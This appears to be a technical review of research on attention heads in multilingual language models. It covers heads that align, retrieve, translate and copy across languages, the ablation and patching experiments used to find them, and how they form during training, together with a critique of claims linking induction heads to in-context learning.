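Token alignment heads appear in every model tested, from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, both pretrained and instruction-tuned. They make up less than 8% of all heads in each model and only about 3% in Mistral-7B, or roughly 30 of its 1,024. Most are in the middle layers, with almost none in the first or last few. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 highest-scoring heads are largely the same across language pairs. In most comparisons between two language pairs, at least 18 of the 20 are shared (a Jaccard index above 0.8).

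The threshold of 0.1 is low. A head that attended to a random token in a 30-token sentence would score about 0.03, and one that moved through the source from left to right could score much higher when the languages have similar word order. A fixed-position baseline, like the one Voita and colleagues used for grammar, would show how many heads pass the threshold without matching words by meaning.

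A head can also score high without putting much of its attention on the source. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system for translating speech while the speaker is still talking. It uses the eight highest-scoring heads for each language pair in Gemma, Google's open model, to estimate which part of the source a new word depends on. In a diagnostic test on 78 texts, only 17% of the attention weight the system uses fell on source tokens, while 81% fell on other parts of the prompt. The system ignores attention outside the source and uses the peak inside it. The selected heads are also late in the network, unlike most of those Liu and colleagues found.

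### Removing the alignment heads

The Translation Score measures only where a head attends (its QK side), so a head could score 1 and still write nothing useful. But when Liu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring heads, translation quality fell by as much as 17 points on BLEU and 25 points on chrF++. Both metrics compare a translation with a human one and score it from 0 to 100. BLEU counts matching runs of words, while chrF++ relies mainly on matching runs of characters. Masking the same number of random heads outside the set made almost no difference.

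When its top 30 token alignment heads are masked, Llama-3.1-8B copies the English source word for word instead of translating it. Its literal copying must therefore still work, which suggests that different heads handle copying and translation. Literal induction may also explain why the copying continues through the whole sentence. Once the model has written one English word from the source, literal induction heads will match it to the source and promote the word that follows. A single failure to switch languages at the start could therefore produce a complete copy, so the ablation doesn't show how much the alignment heads contribute to each later word.

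The effect of masking the heads varied across other multilingual tasks. Scores fell by up to about 10 points on multilingual versions of HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Masking made little difference on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, or on XCOPA, which tests reasoning about causes and effects. On those two tasks, masking random heads often lowered scores more.

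Losses on HellaSwag and ARC are hard to explain if the heads only align a source sentence with its translation, since each question and its answers are in a single language. The model may translate internally, from the language of the question into representations close to English and back. Alternatively, the heads may carry word meanings in general, and translation may depend on this more than other tasks do.

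Liu and colleagues also counted the heads at different stages while training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

| Training steps | Share of heads that pass the 0.1 threshold | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8,000 | Rises to about 8% | chrF++ rises from 12.6 to 45.8 |
| 10,000–64,000 | Steady at about 5% | More than 80% of the final set is already present |
| 64,000–952,000 | Falls to 2.6% | Inactive heads rise to 61.7% of the total |

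The number of alignment heads peaks early, but most of those that remain at the end were already aligning tokens by about step 10,000. chrF++ rises early in training, at the same time as the number of alignment heads, but a model learns many other things in its first 8,000 steps, so the ablations are better evidence that translation depends on these heads.

Liu and colleagues then used the heads to choose training text. They scored each multilingual text by how much worse a model predicts it when the model's top 20 alignment heads are masked, and trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with different amounts of the highest-scoring 1.3%. The chrF++ translation score was 43.9 with the normal mixture, 41.3 with none of this text and 46.7 with three times as much of it. Scores on XStoryCloze, a test of choosing story endings, stayed between 58.2 and 58.4. The chrF++ differences are much smaller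 than the loss from masking, but they come from changing a tiny share of the multilingual data.

### Finding a fact in one language and stating it in another

Retrieval poses a similar problem when the document and the answer are in different languages. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, hid a sentence in a long English text and asked for the information in German, Chinese, Swahili or Afrikaans. To score heads for English answers, they used a Chinese text. One hidden sentence recommends a walk in a Beijing park followed by an espresso. A model with no stored answer has to find the sentence and express it in the language of the answer.

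They call the heads that follow the hidden sentence retrieval-transition heads. They score each head by the fraction of answer tokens for which its largest attention weight falls on the corresponding token of the hidden sentence, which is almost the same as Liu and colleagues' Translation Score. They use a language model, Qwen3-30B, to identify the corresponding tokens. Compared with human annotations of 1,644 Chinese tokens, its precision was 0.67 and its recall 0.89, so about a third of the links it proposed were wrong. Using GPT-4.1 instead led to largely the same heads being selected.

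A head needs a score of only 0.01 to count as a retrieval-transition head, a tenth of Liu and colleagues' threshold. Only 3% to 8% of heads score above 0.1, which is close to the share of token alignment heads in Liu and colleagues' models. The most prominent retrieval-transition heads in Qwen2.5-7B are also in the middle of the network, in layers 14 to 23 of 28. Given the similar definitions, many retrieval-transition heads are probably token alignment heads, but confirming this would require comparing the two directly in one model.

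Patel and colleagues compared these heads with ordinary retrieval heads, which copy an answer from a text in the same language. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two top-15 lists share only two heads for English, German and Swahili, and none for Afrikaans. Patel and colleagues call the overlap minimal, but the two top-50 lists share between 25 and 30 heads, while two random sets of 50 from the model's 784 heads would share about three. Many heads evidently do both kinds of retrieval, even if the best heads for each are mostly different. The ordinary retrieval heads are later in the network, with 18 of the top 50 in the last three layers. That would make sense if earlier heads fetch meaning and later ones fetch exact words.

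To see whether models depend on the heads, Patel and colleagues masked 25 of each kind and tested the models on questions about academic subjects (MMLU-ProX), maths word problems (MGSM) and questions about a passage (MLQA and XQuAD). Each question and its answer were in the same language. The table gives scores averaged over languages, with accuracy for MMLU-ProX and MGSM and F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, for MLQA and XQuAD.

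| Model and task | No heads masked | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-ProX | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MGSM | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLQA | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XQuAD | 31.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-ProX | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MGSM | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
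| Qwen2.5-7B, MLQA | 17.5 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XQuAD | 10.3 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

Contrary to the averages, masking ordinary retrieval heads in Llama did more damage in 5 of the 15 combinations of task and language, including German on both reading tasks. The gap is also smaller when more heads are masked.

Without the retrieval-transition heads, Llama's accuracy on English maths problems fell from 73.2% to 3.6%, even though these problems involve no other language. Without the ordinary retrieval heads, it fell to 56.0%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the retrieval-transition heads connect a language-neutral space, in which the model reasons, to the language of its output. On this view, even an English answer has to be converted from that space into English.

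A less specific explanation is that masking these heads disrupts text generation in general. A model that repeats itself or writes nonsense will fail at maths whatever the masked heads normally do. Patel and colleagues took questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right with all its heads but wrong under both kinds of masking, and used a large language model to classify the wrong answers. On German MMLU-ProX questions, 64% of the answers were incoherent when the retrieval-transition heads were masked, compared with 13% for ordinary retrieval heads. In English the figures were 31% and 10%. The classifier agreed with a human on 78% of a sample of 50.

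*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) also reports damage within single languages. Ablating ten heads that help translation in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B weakened both models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in all eight languages tested. Models therefore seem to need heads found through translation even when they aren't translating.

### Translating a single word

Experiments with sentences test both whether a model finds the right source word and whether it can translate that word. A prompt with only one source word removes most of the difficulty of finding it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, gave Llama-2-7B prompts that consist of the label "English", a word such as "cloud" in quotation marks, and the Chinese name for Chinese, followed by an opening quotation mark. The model must supply the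 Chinese word. They used between 115 and 139 words with single-token answers in each of Chinese, German, Russian and French, and kept the prompts that the model answered correctly.

They then used path patching to find the components that matter, substituting activations from an altered prompt that doesn't ask for a translation and measuring how much the correct word's logit changed. Fewer than 5% of the heads changed it by more than 1%, and these are mostly in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Replacing the top-ranked heads' outputs with their averages reduced English-to-Chinese accuracy substantially, but doing the same to random heads changed it by at most about 2%. Translation directions that share a source or target language have more than 60% of their important heads in common.

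Zhang and colleagues sort the important heads into three roles by where they attend. Source heads attend to the word to be translated, and indicator heads attend to the language names and punctuation that mark the prompt as a translation. Zhang and colleagues define positional heads less clearly, saying in one place that these heads mostly attend to adjacent tokens and in another that they spread their attention evenly over the prompt.

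The altered prompts affect which heads the method can find. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the altered prompt replaces the Chinese label with "Nothing" but keeps "cloud". A head that carries the meaning of "cloud" to the end of the prompt in both runs would have the same output in each, so patching it would change nothing. The method would detect a source head only if its output depends on whether the prompt asks for a translation. To find heads that carry the word itself, a researcher would replace "cloud" with "flower" and keep the languages the same. Zhang and colleagues use several kinds of alteration, so this limit may not apply to all their results. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they refine the method to intervene on only part of a component's activation.

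The word-level results reveal little about how source heads match the right word, because each prompt contains only one source word, but they are more informative about how the model writes the translation. MLPs have almost no effect on the answer up to layer 14. Each important MLP after that changes the correct word's logit by more than 5%, and the last changes it by about 70%. Zhang and colleagues also compared the vectors that enter and leave the MLPs with the unembedding vectors of individual words. The source word becomes visible in the MLPs' input between layers 15 and 25, around where the important heads are, and from layer 15 onward the MLPs' own contributions point increasingly towards the target word. When the model translated "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, those contributions were closest to the English word in layers 16 to 26. These results are consistent with heads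 bringing the source word and the requested language to the end of the prompt, and MLPs producing the translation.

Fine-tuning gives weaker evidence that the chosen heads are important. Training only those heads raised Llama-2-7B's English-to-Chinese BLEU score from 17.0 to 30.7, about the same as training the whole model (30.3). But training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters achieved most of that gain, raising the score to 26.4.

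### Carrying a meaning without its language

Many words span several tokens, and a translation rarely splits in the same places, so a head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or its meaning. The researchers looked for heads that, just before a repeated word such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), raise the probability of its second token. These heads tend to attend to the last token of the word, where the model has usually gathered its full meaning, while literal induction heads attend to the next token to copy. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept induction heads lowered accuracy on translating lists of words, as well as on synonyms and antonyms, but left the copying of random tokens intact. Ablating literal heads did the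 reverse. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and literal heads may also help translate single-token words. The researchers also saved the output of 80 concept induction heads while the model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it into a run that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Spanish prompt's word, but in Chinese. The heads' output had determined the meaning, and the rest of the model had determined the language, as the temple example requires. Patching function vector heads, whose output encodes which task a prompt demonstrates, changed the language and kept the meaning. *Translation Heads* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for whole sentences, heads that identify the target language from heads that carry the instruction to say the same thing as the source.

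## What translation heads share across languages and how they form

A head that follows a sentence in another language has to match words that may have no letters in common. Olsson and colleagues guessed that earlier layers make this possible by giving an English word and its French translation nearly the same vector. If so, the head does ordinary prefix matching on those vectors, as induction heads do when they match text with speech.

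Some evidence for this guess is weaker than it looks. One head may serve many languages by learning a separate rule for each, even if their words have quite different vectors. In related languages, a head may also need only spelling. "Important" is spelled the same in English and French, so a literal induction head can match the two words without using their meaning.

### Choosing the language and keeping the meaning

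In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier and colleagues divide translation into writing in the right language and saying the same thing as the source. They looked for the heads behind each part in Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama models. The 20 translation directions run from English into ten languages and back, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Wolof. Their prompts contain no instruction, only five sentences with translations and then a new sentence. They corrupted these prompts in two ways:

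- **Wrong language:** the example translations are accurate but in other languages, so the prompt no longer shows which language to write in.
- **Wrong meaning:** the example translations are random sentences in the right language, so the prompt no longer shows that the answer should match the source.

They then ran the model on a corrupted prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts, and measured how much this helped:

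$$\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \text{corrupted prompt, head } h \text{ replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{corrupted prompt})$$

Here $y$ is the correct next token. A translated sentence has many tokens, so they measured at the position where predictions from the intact and corrupted prompts differed most. They found largely the same heads when they measured at the first token of the answer.

Only 5 to 10 heads stand out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they are mostly the same in all 20 translation directions. The language heads, which help after the first corruption, are mostly different from the sentence-equivalence heads, which help after the second. In Gemma-3-12B, the lists of the top 5% of heads for each have a Jaccard index of 0.13, which means that about 23% of each list also appears on the other, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

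To test whether these heads are sufficient for translation, Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no examples or instruction. As it wrote, they added the average outputs of the top 1% of language heads and the top 1% of sentence-equivalence heads. The model translated about as well as it did with explicit instructions. It averaged 34.9 BLEU when translating out of English, compared with 37.5 when it had five worked examples. The 37.5 seems to average over both directions, so the two scores may not be directly comparable.

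Adding the output of only one kind of head worked worse. With only the sentence-equivalence heads, the model translated some sentences accurately but into Chinese or Spanish instead of French. With only the language heads, it sometimes wrote just "Vrai" ("True"). But it still produced a good French translation in three of the five sample outputs, perhaps because an English sentence and a push towards French are enough to prompt one.

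Ablating 1% of the heads had different effects depending on the direction, even though the prompt now included an instruction to translate.

| Heads removed | Translating from English | Translating into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses and the output mixes languages | Quality declines gradually and the output stays in English |
| Sentence-equivalence heads | Quality declines gradually, with source text repeated or details lost | Quality collapses but the output stays in English |

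Without the language heads, one French translation began in French, switched to Spanish for "dióxido de carbono" and ended in English. For translation into English, language heads matter less and sentence-equivalence heads matter more. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to training data dominated by English, which makes English the default, but that explains only why language heads matter less.

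They also checked heads found by other researchers. Of the five heads that Zhang and colleagues ranked highest for translating English words into Chinese in Llama-2-7B, four were language heads. This fits Zhang and colleagues' method of removing the target language's name from the prompt, which mainly reveals heads that carry that name. The token alignment heads of Qwen3-1.7B were not among the heads found. Both corruptions leave the sentence to be translated unchanged, so a head that carries its words has nothing to restore. The method finds heads that carry the instruction to translate, but would miss heads that match one word with another.

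### An instruction that works in many languages

The sentence-equivalence signal carries over between languages. Lasnier and colleagues combined the language signal from one translation direction with the equivalence signal from another, and Gemma-3-12B translated about as well as with a matching pair. Wolof, which the model writes poorly, was an exception. The top sentence-equivalence head's average outputs for different directions mostly have cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9 with each other, and about 0 with its average output on ordinary web text. The top language head's outputs are similar mainly when the target language is the same. When projected through the unembedding of a smaller Gemma model, the language signal for French promotes tokens such as "French" and "Québec", and the Swahili signal promotes "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The equivalence signal promotes unrelated tokens in many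 scripts.

Single words give a similar result. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built vectors for translating English words into French, German and Spanish in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each vector was the sum of the average outputs of the heads that matter most when a prompt shows example translations into that language. Adding any one of the vectors to a prompt without examples moved the correct translation up the model's ranking in ten languages, including Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. For "wallet", the words that gained most in Gemma-2-2B included the Chinese and Portuguese translations. The top ten heads for the three vectors also largely overlapped, with eight common to all three in Gemma-2-2B, seven in the Llama model and six in Tiny Aya.

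A better rank doesn't necessarily mean a correct translation. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a word can rise from 10,000th place to 5,000th and still have no chance of being chosen. Removing the vector's direction from the model made the correct translations rank lower but changed accuracy on general benchmarks by at most one or two points.

This seems at odds with the experiment in which Feucht and colleagues changed the output language by patching function vector heads. The choice of heads may explain the difference. Laiyk and colleagues corrupted their prompts by shuffling the translations among the examples. Every answer was still in the target language, so a head that signals only "French" would have had nothing to restore.

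The added vectors help with words in other scripts, so shared spelling can't explain these results. The results aren't evidence for Olsson and colleagues' guess either, because the vectors are averages over many prompts, which mostly cancels out the content of any one sentence. Here the languages share something closer to an instruction to translate than to a common vector for "temple".

### Heads that carry the sentence itself

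*The Interlingua Hypothesis* comes closer to testing the guess. Brinton and colleagues propose that models read a sentence into a space of features that doesn't depend on language, and then write the translation from those features. An interlingua is a common intermediate language of this kind. To find the heads involved, they kept the examples and the languages the same and swapped the source sentence. For a correct translation $r$, they define

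$$M = \log p(r \mid \text{matching source}) - \log p(r \mid \text{different source})$$

A head scores high if moving its output from the mismatched run to the matching run accounts for much of $M$. Running the model separately for every head would take too long, so the paper estimates the effect from the gradient of $M$ with respect to each head's output. It measures this at the last token of the prompt, using 100 samples for each of the 56 ordered pairs of English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew.

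A control repeated the calculation with a target sentence that translates neither source. Averaged over all heads, the effects for real translations were 3.0 times as large as the control effects in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 times as large in Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. For the top ten heads, the ratios were 5.2 and 4.3.

This control is easy to pass, because when neither source matches, the model has little preference for the heads to explain. Brinton and colleagues also ran a better comparison, copying, in which the "translation" is the source sentence in the same language and the matching source matters a great deal. The strongest head in Llama, head 18 in layer 13, had an average effect of 1.08 on translation, 0.20 in the null control and 0.14 on copying, so these heads don't look like ordinary copying heads. The estimate could understate their effect on copying, though, because gradients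 shrink when a model is almost certain of its answer, as it usually is when copying.

The same heads handle translation for nearly every language pair. Nine of Llama's top ten translation heads rank among the 30 strongest in all 56 translation directions, and the tenth does in 55. These ten heads are in layers 13 and 14 of 32, while Aya's top heads are in layers 15 to 20. A head that favours correct translations in one direction nearly always does so in the others. Hebrew and Hindi differ most from the other languages.

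Ablating the ten most helpful heads for each target language lowered BLEU in all eight languages, by roughly twice as much as ablating random heads from the same layers. It also reduced the models' preference for correct answers on GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions in many languages, by more than random ablation did. The grammar results are weaker evidence that the heads matter outside translation. Llama's preference for grammatical sentences fell by 0.092 on average when Brinton and colleagues removed the chosen heads, and by 0.069 when they removed random ones. In Aya, removing random heads reduced this preference more than removing the chosen ones did.

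Two other results fit the hypothesis, though neither involves heads. GlobalMMLU accuracy in the source and target languages explains 74% of the variation in Llama's BLEU scores and 51% of the variation in Aya's, and adding a term for the combination of languages improves this by at most 0.2 percentage points. If a model needed special machinery for each pair of languages, its skill in the two languages separately shouldn't predict how well it translates between them. Brinton and colleagues also trained Llama further on Xhosa, a South African language it knows poorly. Its Xhosa-to-English BLEU score rose from 16.8 to 24.8 with unpaired text, mostly in Xhosa, and to 24.9 with paired translations. Paired text did better from English to Xhosa, at 4.3 against 2.5, although both scores are very low.

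This is good evidence that the same heads carry content between languages as different as Arabic and Spanish, but not that the content has the same form in each. A head's OV circuit could pass along an Arabic vector and a Spanish vector that have little in common, leaving later layers to decode them. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that models probably also use mechanisms specific to translation.

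### Heads that belong to one language

Other heads do matter more for one language than for the rest. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, found them with a score called LAHIS. They multiply each head's output by a gate $m$, normally set to 1, and run the model on Wikipedia text in one language. The score is

$$\text{LAHIS}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|m_h \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h}\right| \cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h} < 0\right)\right]$$

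where $L$ is the loss on a text. The first part estimates how much the loss would change without the head. The second part counts only texts where turning the head up would reduce the loss, meaning that the head is helping. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all heads at once.

For each language, they switched off the top 2% of heads, except those that matter in every language. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for some of the languages.

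| Model and language | All heads on | Random heads off | Language-specific heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

Performance in almost every language dropped most when that language's own heads were removed. Differences in script can't fully explain this, because Indonesian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese all use the Latin alphabet.

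These heads also influence which part of a prompt the model relies on. Liu, Song and colleagues wrote prompts that, for example, gave a person's job as scientist in Chinese and then as teacher in Hindi, and asked about it in English. The models usually answered from the second text. Strengthening the heads for the first text's language, or switching off those for the second text's language, made the models choose the first text about 10 percentage points more often. In a separate test, Mistral-7B often summarised foreign-language articles in English. Only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese, but all of them were after the researchers switched off the 5% of heads that scored highest for English. They didn't compare this with switching off random heads.

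That result complements the ablations in *Translation Heads*, where a model without its language heads drifted into English. Both results suggest that models write English by default, and that researchers can push them toward or away from it. Both studies include Llama-3.2-3B, so comparing their heads directly would be straightforward.

LAHIS is compatible with the finding that the same heads translate between many languages. Both studies used Aya-23-8B, but LAHIS scores heads on predicting ordinary text in one language. Its high-scoring heads are mostly in the lower layers, below the translation heads that Brinton and colleagues found. A possible explanation is that early heads assemble words from the tokens of a particular language and middle layers then work with a form more widely shared across languages, but neither study tests this.

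Liu, Song and colleagues also found heads that matter in every language, about 1% of the total in Aya and 5% in Llama-3.2-3B. Without them, an average score for the models' summaries fell from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama. Some of the output became repetitive or meaningless, so these heads may support text generation in general and have little to do with shared meaning.

### Copying comes first

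The experiments so far used finished models. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) followed the process from the start of training in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Half of its training text was English, and the rest was divided equally among French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese. They saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens. At each checkpoint, they tested the model on 100 words in each of the 72 translation directions, giving it five example translations before each word.

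| Tokens of training | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | Repeats a word from the examples in 33.6% of answers, the peak for this error |
| 7.5 billion | Begins to copy the word it should translate more often than it copies the examples |
| 7–15 billion | Copies in up to 56.3% of answers |
| 9.5 billion | Repeats a word correctly 94.1% of the time when both languages are the same |
| About 11 billion | Produces its first correct translations that share no tokens with the source word |
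| 37 billion (end) | Translates 32.1% of words correctly |

Körner and colleagues place the boundary between the two phases of learning at about 11 billion tokens. In the first phase, the model learns to copy and does it too much. Its copying becomes more precise during this phase, as it moves from repeating any answer in the prompt to repeating the word it was asked about. In the second phase, it learns to translate without shared tokens, and wrong copies become less common.

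Token matches can mislead the model. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, it copied the first token, "irr", and completed it as "irréparable" ("irreparable") instead of the correct "erroné". But the same copying gives the right answer for "incorrectamente", which means "incorrectly" in both Spanish and Portuguese.

To locate the copying inside the model, they estimated which parameters pushed it most strongly towards wrong copies. These were the value matrices ($W_V$) of the attention heads in the first three layers. Halving them reduced the number of exact copies in the finished model from 2,203 to 964 and lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. Doubling them nearly tripled copying. Heads in the first layer can't be induction heads, so some of these heads probably supply information to copying heads in later layers.

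Translation without shared tokens seems to depend on the middle layers, which mature before the model's translation accuracy does. Körner and colleagues replaced layers 10 to 15 of the finished model with the same layers from earlier checkpoints. The hybrid reached 90% of the final accuracy with layers from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, and 98% with layers from 25 billion tokens. The rest of training mostly taught the other layers to use what the middle layers could already do. These experiments replace whole blocks of layers, so they don't identify which heads are responsible. Körner and colleagues connect the two mechanisms with literal and concept induction heads, but they didn't track either kind of head through training.

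The model was trained on far less text than commercial models are. EuroLLM, which is about the same size but was trained on 4 trillion tokens, gets 61.1% of the same words right. The copying phase would also be easy to miss in a longer run. In a study that counted token alignment heads while a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, each step covered about 16 million tokens on average, so the first 11 billion tokens would have taken roughly 700 of the 952,000 steps.

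### Shared meaning or shared spelling

Körner and colleagues sorted their 7,200 word pairs by how much the two words overlap. Copying the source word gives a correct answer in 4.4% of pairs, another 18.5% share some tokens, and 77.1% share none. The model learned the identical pairs first and the partly overlapping ones next, so much of its early success at translation comes from spelling. But spelling can't account for all of its final score of 32.1%. If the model got every overlapping pair right, it would score only 22.9%, so it must also have translated at least about 12% of the pairs with no shared tokens.

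Spelling still causes errors at the end of training. In translation between Spanish and Portuguese, about half of the wrong answers are copies of the source word. Copying is less common between languages with different scripts, where it would rarely help.

The heads that Brinton and colleagues found are harder to explain by spelling, because the same heads are important for translating between Arabic and Hindi as between Spanish and French. If they mostly copied names and numbers, which may look alike in two languages even when the rest of the sentence doesn't, they should have mattered more in the copying control than they did.

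The most direct evidence for a shared form of meaning is still the patching experiment by Feucht and colleagues, in which concept induction heads carried the meaning of a Spanish word into a Chinese answer. But that experiment is about what heads write, while Olsson and colleagues' guess is about what they match. When Körner and colleagues read predictions from intermediate layers, they found that the words for a concept in all nine languages have similar probabilities until the upper layers. However, a word's probability in an early layer isn't a reliable guide to what that layer represents, and they note that they didn't examine the underlying vectors directly.

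Words that look the same but mean different things would test whether a head matches by spelling or by meaning. "Pain" is French for "bread", so a researcher could give a model "She ate the bread despite the pain." followed by "Elle a mangé le pain malgré la douleur." At the French "pain", a head that matches by spelling should attend to the full stop after the English "pain", while a head that matches by meaning should attend to "despite", which follows "bread". Running this test on the checkpoints Körner and colleagues have released could show whether individual heads change from one kind of match to the other during training, or whether new heads take over.

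## The claim that semantic induction heads bring in-context learning

Ren and colleagues also trained a model from scratch and compared how its semantic induction heads and its few-shot ability grew. They concluded that the formation of these heads "plays a crucial role" in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues made the same form of argument for literal induction heads, but with evidence from many more models and several kinds of experiment.

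### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, saving snapshots of each during training. In the larger models, the token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. In small models, all of these changes happened earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens. Ordinary one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of them. Olsson and colleagues call this transition the phase change.

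They think it very unlikely that two sharp changes would coincide by chance across so many models, but they list other explanations for the link. Models may learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would enable induction heads and many other mechanisms at once. The largest models also had only about 15 snapshots, so two changes can look simultaneous when they aren't. And a constant token-loss difference after the window doesn't mean the same mechanism keeps producing it, since the loss at token 50 continues to improve.

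To test the link, they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. In this "smeared key" design, each head can mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

The number $\alpha$ is learned separately for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. The mixing does the job of the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this mixing, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual.

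Olsson and colleagues graded each of their six arguments by model size. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning.

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture moves both | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
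| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | No evidence |
| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | No evidence | Plausibility |
| The mechanism could generalise | Weak, mechanistic | No evidence |
| Large models resemble small ones | No evidence | Analogy |

"Plausibility" refers to the translation and pattern-matching heads, a handful of examples from one model. "Analogy" means that the measurements look alike in small and large models, so the mechanism may be the same. The overall grade for large models is "medium, correlational".

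### Three levels of in-context learning

Ren and colleagues trained a model with 20 layers of 16 heads each on SlimPajama, a public text collection. Their heatmaps come from a different model, InternLM2-1.8B. Training ran for 40,000 steps of about 4 million tokens each (about 160 billion in total), and they saved a checkpoint every 200 steps.

They divide in-context learning into three levels, hypothesizing that a model learns the surface form of a prompt before its underlying rule. The lowest level, loss reduction, is a version of the token-loss difference. The next, format compliance, means giving an answer of the right type, such as a number when the examples end in numbers. The highest, pattern discovery, also requires the answer to be correct.

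The tasks for the upper two levels use made-up labels. In one, the label is 0 for a fruit followed by a month and 1 for a month followed by a fruit. A prompt might contain "apple, January: 0" and "April, orange: 1", then end with "pear, May:". Answering with any number counts as format compliance, but only 0 counts as pattern discovery. Harder versions have four labels (one each for fruit–fruit, fruit–month, month–fruit and month–month) or nine.

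Four more tasks ask whether two words are related. The examples are pairs labelled "true", such as a subject and its verb or a part and its whole, and pairs labelled "false", which always consist of an animal and a month. So "wheel, car" would be true and "horse, March" false.

This is the order in which the abilities and the heads developed.

| Step | Tokens so far | Ability | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
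| 0 | 0 | Loss reduction begins | The relation index of some heads begins to rise |
| 200 | 0.8 billion | – | Some copying scores begin to rise |
| 400–800 | 1.6–3.3 billion | Format compliance begins, first with two labels, then four, then nine | – |
| 1,000 | 4.1 billion | Format is nearly always right with 20 examples | Some copying scores begin to fall |
| 1,000–2,000 | 4.1–8.2 billion | Pattern discovery begins | The relation index of other heads begins to rise |
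| 10,000 | 41 billion | Accuracy levels off | – |

Ren and colleagues saw loss reduction from the start of training, whereas in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, most of it came during the phase change. The difference probably comes from how each group measured it. Olsson and colleagues compare the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, while Ren and colleagues compare the loss on tokens 50–100 or 450–500 with the average over the first 50. The first few words of a text are hard to predict because there is little context, so even a model that has learned only common word pairs does better a little later. Comparing with the first 50 tokens counts this improvement, while comparing with the 50th leaves most of it out.

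Literal induction heads probably formed in this run before the model could follow a format. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the step at which induction heads begin to form is roughly

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in each training step and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. If the sequences in Ren and colleagues' run were between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens long, the formula gives a step between about 260 and 360. This is a slight extrapolation, because Aoyama and colleagues' largest steps had 2 million tokens, but it fits the copying scores, which began to rise at step 200. It also supports Ren and colleagues' view that copying produces format compliance, since copying any earlier label gives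 an answer of the right type.

### The inference and its best case

The conclusion about semantic induction heads depends on four premises:

1. During training, some heads come to promote tokens related to the one they attend to.
2. They do so at about the time that pattern discovery begins.
3. Pattern discovery requires the model to relate words to one another.
4. Nothing else that develops at that time explains the new ability.

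There is a reasonable case for this claim. Copying an arbitrary earlier label would be right only half the time with two labels, a quarter with four and a ninth with nine. To do better, the model has to work out the kinds of words and their order. Ren and colleagues also point out that copying scores begin to fall in some heads just as pattern discovery begins, and suggest that copying can produce wrong answers.

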